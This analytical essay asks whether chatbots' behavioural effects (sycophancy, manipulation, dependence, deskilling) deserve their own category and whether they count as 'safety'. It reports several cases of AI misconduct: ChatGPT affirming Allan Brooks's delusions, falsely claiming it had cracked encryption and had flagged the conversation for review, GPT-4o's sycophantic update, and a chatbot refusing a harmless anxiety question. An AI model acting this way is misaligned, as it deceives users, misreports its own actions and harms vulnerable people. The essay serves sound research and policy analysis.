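Responsible-AI frameworks have good reason to give behavioural effects their own category if the effects are harmful, distinct from accuracy, bias and security problems, and similar to one another, and if the category would lead to new tests. Someone could accept the first three conditions and still see no point in the category if it led to no new tests.

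### Whether the effects are harmful

The premise requires only that some behavioural effects are harmful, and the lower exam results of the Turkish pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot are enough to establish that. It holds even though four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot made no detectable difference to people's wellbeing, and even though the evidence for the worst outcomes, mostly case reports and lawsuits, does little to show that AI systems caused them.

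The evidence for graver harm is more suggestive than conclusive. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes research on "delusional spirals", in which a person proposes a grandiose or paranoid idea and the model keeps affirming it. Among the people whose conversations the researchers collected, some had their relationships or careers ruined, and one died by suicide. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems about times when a chatbot had affected them badly. About half of the 290 incidents they analysed interfered with daily activities, and some effects lasted a year or more. The survey accepted only people who had already had a bad experience, so it shows what kinds of harm users report, but not how common those harms are.

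### The removal test

Suppose that everything a system outputs is true, that it treats every group alike and that no attacker can interfere with it. Tests of accuracy, bias and security would miss any harm it still causes.

Perfect security would stop an outsider from planting instructions that make a chatbot push a product, but it would not stop the developer from adding them. A bias test could reveal that a chatbot manipulates one group more than another, but the developer could pass the test by manipulating everyone equally. Of the three, accuracy has the strongest claim to cover these effects.

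| Effect | Harm that perfect accuracy would remove | Harm that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Invented deadlines, exaggerated dangers, false claims of expert support | One-sided selections of true facts, true offers timed for a lonely evening |
| Dependence | Attachment based on a chatbot's false claims to love or need its user | Neglected friends and work, failed attempts to cut down |
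| Over-reliance | All of it | None |
| Deskilling and missed learning | Losses that matter only because the tool makes mistakes | Loss of skills that people need when the tool is unavailable, or value for their own sake |

The critic clearly wins on over-reliance, because if a system is never wrong, its quality warrants accepting every answer. Even a large improvement short of perfection would remove much of the harm, because users who no longer check would have fewer errors to miss. (Some of the gain would be lost if they also checked less.)

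Missed learning is different because the Turkish pupils would not have learned more from a chatbot that was always right. They would still have been copying solutions they had not worked out. Accuracy does even less to reduce dependence. If a man talks to a companion chatbot until three every morning and keeps missing work, correcting its factual errors will not make him stop. It might make the problem worse, since a more accurate chatbot is useful for more things, which gives him more reasons to open it.

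### Manipulation by true statements

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), comes close to applying the removal test to sycophancy. The researchers simulated conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to how strongly she believes each answer. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence and reports one. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, assuming that the chatbot chose impartially which piece to report.

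Each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes evidence up if necessary. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even when a chatbot was sycophantic in 10% of its replies, it happened significantly more often than with the impartial one.

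The researchers then restricted the chatbot to true evidence. The user became deluded less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot.

The simulation's settings show why. When the user states the wrong answer, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can support her unless both pieces of evidence point the other way, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It therefore supports her 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would do so 40% of the time. When she states the right answer, it reports evidence against her only if it has nothing else, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If *p* is her confidence in the wrong answer, then:

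**Probability of hearing evidence for the wrong answer = 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) = 0.16 + 0.48*p***

At *p* = 0.5, the chance that a reply supports the wrong answer is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once she is about 71% sure of the wrong answer, that chance rises above 50%, so each reply is more likely to strengthen her mistaken belief than to weaken it. If she starts from an even chance, she reaches this point after hearing three more reports for the wrong answer than against it. A lead of twelve makes her 99% sure, even though every one of those reports can be true.

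This result shows that the effect can happen, but not how often. The researchers chose the settings somewhat arbitrarily, and their user learns about the question only from the chatbot, whereas a real person might ask a doctor. The result also partly supports the critic's view, because requiring true evidence reduced the number of delusions.

Each reply from the truthful chatbot would pass an accuracy test in NIST's sense, even though its selection of facts is one-sided. To catch the problem, a tester would have to compare the user's final beliefs with the truth, which is an outcome test. The best defence of the existing categories is that a one-sided selection is itself inaccurate, so a good enough accuracy test would catch it. But this broadens the meaning of "accuracy" to include the outcome test, so a critic who made this argument would be accepting the new test and objecting only to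 its name.

Transparency, another of NIST's seven characteristics, is a more promising alternative. If users knew that a chatbot tends to agree with them, they could discount its agreement. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated this too, with a user who understands the chatbot's strategy and tries to work out how sycophantic it is. This simulated user became deluded less often than the unsuspecting one but was still vulnerable, even when the chatbot reported only true evidence. A warning label would therefore probably help but not solve the problem.

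### Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Within three weeks he had spent 300 hours talking to it and believed he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that he skipped meals, slept less and fell behind at work. He also wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and other organisations. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him.

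Most of this case, often cited as an example of psychological harm from chatbots, fails the removal test. ChatGPT called a vague idea about time and numbers "revolutionary". It claimed that it had cracked industry-standard encryption and could work on its own while Brooks slept. When he wondered whether his warnings had drawn unwelcome attention, it wrote that at least one security agency was probably watching him. All of this was false or baseless. Brooks asked on the first night whether he sounded delusional, and an accurate assessment of his mathematics then would probably have ended the episode.

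ChatGPT kept telling Brooks falsehoods after he realised what had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The transcript is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. When Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it had no way to do so.

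Some of the harm to Brooks might have occurred even if ChatGPT had been perfectly accurate. It called one of his early remarks "incredibly insightful", which is an opinion that no fact-check could refute, and accuracy tests do not limit how long a conversation lasts. But it is hard to imagine Brooks giving up sleep for three weeks if the chatbot had told him that the formulas did not work. His case is therefore weak evidence that harm remains when accuracy is perfect.

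The Brooks case is much better evidence that ordinary accuracy tests can miss falsehoods of this kind. Brooks stopped believing his theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. The reporters later gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked each to write the next reply. Both went along with the delusion, much as ChatGPT had. A test that asks each question in a fresh conversation could therefore give full marks to a model that would confirm the same falsehood after a long conversation. A critic would rightly say that longer accuracy tests could be enough to fix this.

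ChatGPT's role in causing the episode is also uncertain. Brooks regularly used cannabis, and used more as the stress grew. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company had tested the update before release and was unusually frank about the results in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

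| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations, mostly of direct harm by malicious users | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy | No specific test before release |
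| Emotional reliance | Research under way, but not part of the release process |

OpenAI went ahead with the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it now considers wrong. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, probably contributed to the sycophancy. The update also included other changes, such as better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

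More of this case remains after the removal test. Accuracy would cover false praise, such as calling a hopeless business plan brilliant. But OpenAI also found that the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". A reply can do all of these without making a false statement. If a user has quarrelled with his brother, a benchmark could not score the reply "you have every right to be angry" as true or false, and the reply does not treat any group differently from another.

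OpenAI describes the model's behaviour but not its effects on users, so the episode is poor evidence of how much harm the update caused. It does show that a model with a serious behavioural fault can pass a broad set of tests.

The user trial suggests that measuring people is not enough. It was the only check that recorded how real users responded, and its results favoured release because it measured signs of approval, such as ratings and patterns of use. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A test of behavioural effects has to specify which outcomes count as bad before the results come in, or a user who returns every night will look like a success.

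### Whether the effects belong together

Even if these harms fall outside the existing categories, they don't necessarily need a single new one, because manipulation, dependence and habit change have different causes. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement, dependence can grow out of comfort that is honestly given, and people can lose a skill because help is always available. A developer may also have chosen a manipulative tactic on purpose, but hardly any developer intends for users to lose a skill.

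The remedies differ too, and some conflict. A tutor that withholds solutions protects learning, but withholding help from an anxious person may do damage. One participant in the survey by Chandra, Naik and colleagues asked a chatbot about techniques for reducing anxiety, and its refusal to answer made the anxiety worse. Ending long conversations might help a dependent user but would hinder a programmer with a deadline.

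Established categories are not much tidier, though. Security covers stolen passwords, poisoned training data and attacks that take a service offline. These have different causes and remedies, but one team can handle them because its members all ask what an attacker could do and share methods for finding out. Researchers who study behavioural effects all ask what people do differently because of the system. To answer that, they need a comparison group, weeks or months of follow-up, separate results for vulnerable users and ethical approval. A team that can run such a study of dependence has most of what it needs to run one of lost skills.

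The effects also overlap in practice. Chandra, Naik and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts, such as loneliness or a history of trauma, and found no one-to-one match between behaviours and impacts. In their composite stories, which are based on the survey, harmful advice made one character lose trust in the chatbot but led to physical harm for another, who was already struggling with her body image. Two other characters lost their sense of being an individual, one because the chatbot refused to help and the other because it was too persuasive. Separate teams that each looked for one behaviour or one harm could easily miss such combinations.

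The premise seems only partly right. One group could sensibly study and measure all three effects, but a single pass mark or a single fix for them would make little sense.

### Whether a name changes what gets tested

Chandra, Naik and colleagues argue that earlier taxonomies under-represent psychological risks by treating them as a sub-category of broader AI risks. Their own taxonomy shows that these risks are hard to separate from others, since several of its 19 behaviours, including misinformation, stereotyping and access to private data, fall under existing categories.

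*Towards Trustworthy AI* examines users' complaints about seven families of chatbots, drawn from 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments on Reddit. A language model assigned each reported risk to one of NIST's seven characteristics, and its labels matched human labels for 87% of a sample of 200. NIST's list has no separate heading for behavioural effects, and complaints that resemble them appear under at least four of the seven.

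| NIST characteristic | Share of all reported risks | Related complaints placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.39% | Over-reliance and overfitting (0.64%) |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.35% | Deceptive or manipulative behaviour (0.50%), opaque engagement-driven behaviour (0.41%), deceptive human-likeness (0.32%) |
| Secure and resilient | 9.27% | Manipulative interaction (0.40%) |
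| Safe | 6.39% | Emotional over-reliance, reinforcement of negative behaviour |

A company that organised its work this way might send complaints about manipulation to its security staff, who look for intruders, and complaints about emotional over-reliance to people who look for dangerous advice, so neither group would see the whole pattern. But some of the labels are ambiguous. "Manipulative interaction" appears in a list of attacks on chatbots, so it may refer to users who manipulate the chatbot. The researchers also required the language model to choose one of the seven characteristics, so the study could not have shown that an eighth was needed. The small percentages also do not show that behavioural effects are rare, because people who notice a wrong answer at once may never notice that they have stopped calling their friends.

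Brooks's complaints to OpenAI are a more concrete example. According to Adler, Brooks told the company's support team that the experience had had a severe psychological impact on him. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he protested that he was reporting psychological harm, the next reply was a general message about hallucinations, the usual word for a model's false statements. In effect, OpenAI had treated his complaint first as a matter of personalisation and then as one of accuracy. DT Next reports that a support agent later acknowledged that the case "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors".

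OpenAI could also have detected the problem with automatic classifiers for signs of emotional use and over-validation, which it had developed and published with MIT. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that when Adler ran them on the transcript, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. These figures would be more informative if someone had published how often the same classifiers flag harmless conversations. In an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler argued that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

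These examples also support the most serious objection to the premise, that OpenAI had already named the problem. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were working on emotional reliance. Yet OpenAI had no test for either problem that could stop a release. Within days of the rollback, it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, without waiting for a framework to create a category. Public embarrassment may motivate companies more than a formal category does.

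The objection holds for a category that is only a name, but not for one that also has measurements, a threshold and a consequence for crossing it. OpenAI had a name and some measurements for these effects, but no threshold or consequence. After the rollback, it promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and users liked the model. Under that rule, the experts' unease could have stopped the April update. A critic could still ask for the same rule under "accuracy" or "safe", and the GPT-4o case doesn't rule that out, but it does show that these effects need a test that can delay a release.

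Such a test might not be enough. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asked what the tests would have shown if it had. Testing before release also doesn't address problems in a model that people are already using. OpenAI published its promise on 2 May 2025, after returning users to the earlier version of GPT-4o, and Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi four days later.

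## Whether such effects belong under the word safety

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release, which gives them the same weight as safety problems. Whether they are safety problems depends on what "safety" means. Its most settled meaning is the one engineers use for systems such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, and many behavioural effects fall outside it.

### The engineers' definition

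In safety science, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as a dominant definition, especially in industry, though not the only one. Safety in this sense depends on where and how people use a system, so the same chatbot might be safe as a mathematics tutor but unsafe on a crisis line.

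The word "unacceptable" makes safety partly a value judgement. Suppose one in 100,000 owners of a power saw loses a fingertip each year, and a toy injures children at the same rate. A regulator might accept the saw and ban the toy, because the saw is useful, its owners are adults who chose the risk, and nobody knows how to make a harmless saw. The regulator can measure the injury rate, but has to judge how much those reasons should count. Fearnley and Habli point out that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk, and that the level considered acceptable varies with the industry and the use.

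Judging whether a saw is safe involves values, so behavioural effects cannot be excluded from safety just because judging them does too. A better argument for limiting safety to physical harm is that people agree about it. Almost everyone thinks a broken leg is bad, and hospitals can count broken legs.

Some behavioural effects meet the engineers' definition. If AI tools leave doctors worse at finding adenomas, some patients may develop cancers that doctors would once have prevented. Safety researchers already study how crowded cockpit displays overload pilots, because an overloaded pilot reacts more slowly. In both cases, the harm under this definition is the cancer or the crash, and the change in the doctor or pilot matters only as a cause. A student who can no longer write an essay without a chatbot endangers nobody's health, so the definition excludes that effect.

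### The proposal to add psychological harm

In *Risk of What?*, a draft from January 2025, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues propose extending "safety" to cover psychological as well as physical harm. They would leave out systemic harm, meaning damage to communities, institutions or social structures, such as racial bias in access to healthcare or the erosion of democratic norms.

Fearnley and colleagues leave out systemic harm mainly for practical reasons. Safety assessors identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and how severe it is, and then judge whether the risk is acceptable. Systemic harms are hard to assess at each step because they develop over years and depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the AI system. A tester cannot identify them from a model's outputs alone. Fearnley and colleagues also worry that a discipline responsible for every social ill would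 no longer have a clear scope.

Psychological harm seems more manageable to them because psychologists already have questionnaires for distress and health services collect data on mental illness. To sketch how an assessment might work, they use a bow-tie diagram, which maps the causes and consequences of an unwanted event and the safeguards against each.

One example of the harm is a reply from Google's Gemini, which answered a question about households headed by grandparents by calling the user a burden on society and asking them to die. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested three chatbots with prompts that included phrases such as "thinspiration", and 23% of the replies promoted eating disorders. Another example concerns clinicians, who may never talk to the AI themselves. Dora, an automated assistant, holds routine telephone consultations with patients in Britain's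 National Health Service. If it takes all the easy cases, clinicians may see only the hard ones and burn out sooner.

The proposal also rests on a precedent from social media, which led lawmakers to treat psychological harm as a matter of online safety. Fearnley and colleagues think the same should apply to AI. Section 234 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". The Act also makes it an offence to knowingly send a false message, without a reasonable excuse, intending to cause "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. Australia's parliament went further in 2024 and banned children under 16 from social media.

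The precedent shows that a legislature can group the two kinds of harm together, but it is much weaker evidence that the legislature was right to do so. Fearnley and colleagues think there is ample evidence of psychological harm from social media, but the large studies of adolescents that Šucha cites found only small associations. The British offence also has a higher threshold than the proposal because it excludes trivial harm.

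### Whether a low bar makes every system unsafe

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They deliberately chose a low threshold, so the definition includes passing frustration as well as mental illness. In their view, a higher threshold, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, would not reflect what users experience.

Under this definition, a moment's frustration counts as harm, but a system that causes it is still safe if the risk is acceptable. Without this separate threshold for safety, every system would be unsafe, because every piece of software frustrates somebody. Engineers reason the same way about a car seat belt that sometimes bruises its wearer.

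This answer is logically sound, but it leaves much for the risk assessor to decide. If a chatbot upset one user in ten for an hour and caused months of depression in one in 100,000, an assessor multiplying likelihood by severity would have to decide how many hours of upset are as bad as one case of depression.

| One depression is as bad as | Risk from upset | Risk from depression | Larger risk |
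|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of upset | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01 | Upset |
| 10,000 hours of upset | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1 | Equal |
| 100,000 hours of upset | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1 | Depression |

No experiment can supply the figure in the first column. Engineers must weigh bruises against deaths in a similar way, but they can rely on decades of established practice, which does not yet exist for chatbots.

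The low bar has a more awkward consequence for behavioural effects, because some designs that protect people also annoy them. A tutor that gives hints instead of the solution will frustrate a pupil who wants to finish. A chatbot that takes the other person's side when users describe a quarrel will upset some of them, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic model. A developer who only minimised distress could end up with a product that gives ready-made answers and flatters its users. Fearnley and colleagues could reply that an acceptable risk is one worth running for the benefits, and that learning is a benefit. But then the assessor has to measure learning as well as distress.

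### Distress without changed behaviour, and the reverse

The proposal was not written with dependence or lost skills chiefly in mind, and it covers them unevenly. These cases are invented:

| Case | Psychological harm, as distress | Behavioural effect |
|---|---|---|
| A man cannot stop talking to a companion chatbot at night, misses work because of it and is miserable | Yes | Yes |
| A woman lets most of her friendships lapse for a companion chatbot, could not easily give it up and is happy | No | Yes |
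| A programmer loses the ability to debug and never notices | No | Yes |
| A user reads an abusive reply, is upset all evening and carries on as before | Yes | No |
| A clinician who never uses the AI burns out because it takes the easy patients | Yes | No, because she is not a user |

Psychological harm and behavioural effects are overlapping categories. Dependence accompanied by distress belongs to both. Dependence that the user is happy with is only a behavioural effect, as is a loss of skill that causes no distress. Successful manipulation may also be only a behavioural effect, because people who never notice it are not distressed by it.

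The best defence of the proposal is that risk concerns the future. The woman may be desperate if the company closes the chatbot down, as some Replika users were when their app changed, and the programmer may fail a job interview. An assessor who asks about likely as well as present distress will catch more of these cases. But distress still seems to be the wrong reason for concern. If the company could guarantee the chatbot for life, the woman would still have lost her friends, even though the risk of distress would largely disappear.

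Fearnley and colleagues seem partly drawn to this view themselves. Their list of psychological harms for assessors to look for includes "cognitive atrophy" next to depression, although a person's thinking can presumably weaken without any suffering. They could fix the definition by adding loss of mental ability. It would then cover the programmer, but also the accountant who has forgotten long division, so it would need a way to exclude losses that do not matter.

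### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. A concept creeps vertically when people apply it to milder cases, and horizontally when they apply it to new kinds of cases. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. The concept crept vertically when they began to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally when they included adults at work and messages online.

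Fearnley and Habli, who also worked on *Risk of What?*, argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has broadened in the same way. It has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk (the possibility that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), and vertically to include milder effects on mood and mental wellbeing.

Existential risk is an odd example, since human extinction would harm human health on any definition. The main new element is how speculative the risk is, although Fearnley and Habli are also thinking of the loss of human agency, which need not injure anyone.

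Fearnley and Habli include severe psychological injury, such as trauma, in the traditional definition of safety, whereas *Risk of What?* describes traditional safety as almost entirely about physical harm. If Fearnley and Habli are right, adding psychological harm mostly means lowering the severity threshold that engineers already had. Distressing dependence could then count as a milder form of a recognised harm, and the argument would be about how severe it has to be. Contented dependence and painless loss of skill would be horizontal additions, meaning new kinds of effect. Anyone who wants to include them has to explain why a change that hurts nobody's health is a matter of safety, which is harder to argue.

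Fearnley and Habli attribute the widening of the term largely to the technology. A chatbot talks to millions of people about anything and adapts to each of them, whereas a nuclear power station has well-defined boundaries and known ways of failing. Concern for vulnerable users further lowers the threshold for what counts as a safety problem, since a reply that would not bother most adults might harm a teenager in crisis. Older safety practice has some precedent for this in its special standards for children's toys.

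Supporters of a broad definition of safety see two benefits. First, assessors who consider more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how these interact, as when exhausted clinicians make mistakes that injure patients. Second, when "safe" could mean several things, a developer has to state which harms its safety case covers and for whom. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A company that called its homework chatbot safe for 14-year-olds, for instance, would have to state whether it had checked that they still learned anything.

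The unclear scope of "safety" causes problems within the field, where researchers now argue over which risks count, who gets to define them and whose methods carry authority. The outcome influences funding and regulation. The unclear scope also makes "safetywashing" easier, which means presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety. For example, a developer could announce that its new companion chatbot is safer because it makes fewer factual errors, although this would not help users who cannot stop using it.

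Haslam's critics and followers have also warned that broad concepts can turn ordinary experience into illness and make severe cases seem trivial. "Addiction" was one of Haslam's original examples, and the concept can now expand further to cover chatbot use. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. People did form bonds that mattered to them, but the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Calling every heavy user an addict makes it harder to recognise the few who have repeatedly tried to stop and failed.

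Fearnley and Habli warn that the word "safety" becomes useless if everything is a safety issue, but that a definition confined to the traditional harms would miss real damage. They do not say whether widening the definition is progress, and they advise people to be explicit about what they mean by the word. That advice is sensible, but it does not settle whether lost skills and contented dependence count as safety issues.

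### A word for every value

John Tasioulas, who directs the University of Oxford's institute for ethics in AI, objected to the declaration that governments issued at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In a comment that Fearnley and Habli quote, he complained that it stretched the meaning of safety beyond threats to life and limb to include human rights, the UN's development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun".

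Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist at Semafor, similarly complained in 2024 that "AI safety" was used as an umbrella term for almost any drawback of automation. He compared it with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects people from physical harm at work. Nobody expects OSHA to prevent discrimination or to retrain workers who lose their jobs.

Fearnley and Habli find two worries in these remarks, that safety staff would have too much to do and that the word "safety" would stop meaning anything definite. Both are reasonable if the list of values has no end. They apply less to a category limited to harmful changes in what users do, because a team can define those changes, look for them in a trial and report that it found none. This reply depends on the narrower definition, because a category for every behavioural effect would include the exercise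 coach that gets people walking, and Albergotti could fairly add it to his list.

Albergotti's comparison with OSHA also supports less than it seems to, because it is a good argument for dividing the work between specialists but gives little reason to leave part of it undone. OSHA can leave discrimination alone because another US agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, deals with it. If a chatbot company has nobody responsible for lost skills or contented dependence, keeping those problems out of the safety staff's work does not assign them to anyone else.

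Chandra and colleagues unexpectedly lend him some support, because they object to filing psychological risks under broader headings. A very broad "safety" heading, with dependence listed somewhere below cyberattacks and biological weapons, could easily hide such risks. Their argument supports giving behavioural effects their own heading, but it gives no particular reason to call that heading safety.

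### Ethics, consumer protection and public health

Fearnley and colleagues would assign the harms they exclude from safety to ethics. They say safe AI concerns physical and psychological harm, while ethical AI also covers social, moral, cultural, political and economic harm. They describe safe systems as a subset of ethical ones, but their argument implies that ethical systems are a subset of safe ones, because on their account a system must be safe to be ethical but can be safe without being ethical.

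The ethics label can cover the woman who is happy with her chatbot but has lost her friends, because people can ask whether her life has gone worse without first showing that she suffers. But Fearnley and colleagues concede that turning high-level ethical principles into working practice is still a long way off. If safety has tests and thresholds while ethics has mostly principles, their dividing line puts painless effects in the category developers are least likely to measure.

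Consumer protection has more force, at least after harm has occurred. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide. She accused the company of negligence and deceptive trade practices, and it denied the allegations. Such lawsuits concern how a company treated its customer, so they are well suited to cases of manipulation, especially hidden sales tactics or false claims about what a chatbot is. They are less useful when users are content to depend on a chatbot, because a customer who got what was advertised, such as a pupil who did finish homework faster, has little to complain about.

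The public health label has the most momentum. In February 2026 Fairplay (2026), a US charity that campaigns against technology companies' treatment of children, announced that it was joining the launch of an AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. By October the coalition was called the AI Psychological Research Coalition. It held its first conference, for psychologists and civil society leaders, on 19 and 20 October at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, according to its *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026).

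"We are in a public health emergency," said Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, one of the event's partners, as SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports. Participants agreed on seven areas in urgent need of research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- cognitive functioning, including learning
- social functioning, including attachment and relationships
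- emotion regulation and identity
- over-reliance and dependency, including "addictive-like" use
- how people get and judge information
- the development of children and adolescents

This list fits behavioural effects much better than a definition based on distress does, because it covers the pupil who learns less and the woman who drops her friends, whether or not they are unhappy.

The word "emergency" is harder to defend. A list of seven areas that urgently need research is partly an admission that the evidence is not in yet, and the coalition describes its literature review as an effort to bridge research and advocacy. Some of the available figures are also modest. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, of whom 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of those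 also had help from elsewhere. This counts against the idea that chatbots have already replaced friends, parents and counsellors for most teenagers in distress. It doesn't refute Hashad, because a teenager can become dependent on a chatbot without thinking of it as mental health support.

More cautious bodies have also adopted the public-health framing. In March 2026, an expert workshop for the World Health Organization recommended that governments, health systems and industry treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern. According to SmarterArticles, the recommendation covers all generative AI, not only products meant for mental health, and the experts also wanted long-term tracking of outcomes such as emotional dependence. The American Psychological Association (2025) warned in a health advisory that products such as ChatGPT and Character.AI had little or no evidence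 base, expert input or monitoring after release.

Public health has the most to offer in monitoring. Health agencies are used to following whole populations for years and taking small average effects seriously when millions of people are exposed. They can also study exposure to many products at once, so a population survey is much more likely than any one company's trial to find harm that products cause only in combination.

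The public health approach has gaps too. A programmer's lost debugging skill is not obviously a health problem, and calling it one would be the kind of concept creep that Haslam described. Public health and safety also act at different stages. A national survey might show that 15-year-olds see less of each other than they did three years ago, but it would come too late to stop the release of the models responsible, and it might not identify them.

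## Who decides that a change in behaviour is a harm

A survey can show that people see less of their friends than they did before chatbots spread, but it can't show that they are worse off, since some may prefer how they now spend their time. Anyone who calls the change a harm has to say by whose standard, and many adults would say that only their own standard counts.

### The objection from autonomy

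The objection to a behavioural category runs as follows:

1. Adults are entitled to shape their own habits and attachments, including unwise ones.
2. Calling a habit unsafe invites companies and governments to prevent it.
3. A safety category for behavioural effects would call some adults' habits unsafe.
4. Such a category would therefore license paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good.

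Some ChatGPT users have made this complaint themselves. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, one compared the company to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away" (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*).

The second premise is the weakest, because there are milder responses than prevention. A developer can tell users what a trial found, or offer a less chatty setting. Other measures restrict only the developer. For example, if a regulator forbade developers to train chatbots to plead with users to stay, users could still talk for as long as they liked.

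According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the service could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked. An adult who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could therefore lose that model in the conversations where warmth mattered most.

Children are the easiest exception, since the first premise concerns adults. In practice, it is hard to tell who is a child. OpenAI (2026) has introduced software that predicts whether a user is under 18, but any such software will sometimes treat an adult as a child.

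Hidden influence is another exception. If a company has secretly trained a companion chatbot to make people feel guilty about leaving, a user's long evenings with it are not simply her own choice, and stopping the practice protects her freedom to choose. This argument depends on showing that the influence was hidden and that it changed the user's behaviour.

Finally, some changes weaken the ability to choose. John Stuart Mill, who defended people's freedom to harm themselves, made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, because it gives up the freedom he was defending. A person who has tried twice to stop using a chatbot and failed has lost some of that freedom too. However, marriages and mortgages also narrow later choices, so this reply works only when there is evidence that someone has lost the ability to choose, such as failed attempts to stop.

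None of these replies covers an adult who knows how her chatbot works, could stop using it and is glad of it.

### Four standards applied to one user

Martin, an invented user, is 58 and has moved to a new town after a divorce. He is lonely, wants to make friends and plans to join a choir. In the meantime, he installs a companion chatbot for company, though he has told his brother that he would be embarrassed to end up confiding in a machine. Six months later, he talks to it for two hours every evening, has never been to the choir and sees people less often than when he arrived. He also feels less lonely, and says the chatbot is the best thing that has happened to him since the move.

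Martin is mostly worse off by the standard of what he wanted before he used the chatbot, because he wanted friends and dreaded this outcome. But he also wanted to be less lonely, and now he is. Earlier wishes can also be a poor guide to whether a change is harmful, since a man who was embarrassed by the idea of therapy may be right to change his mind after trying it.

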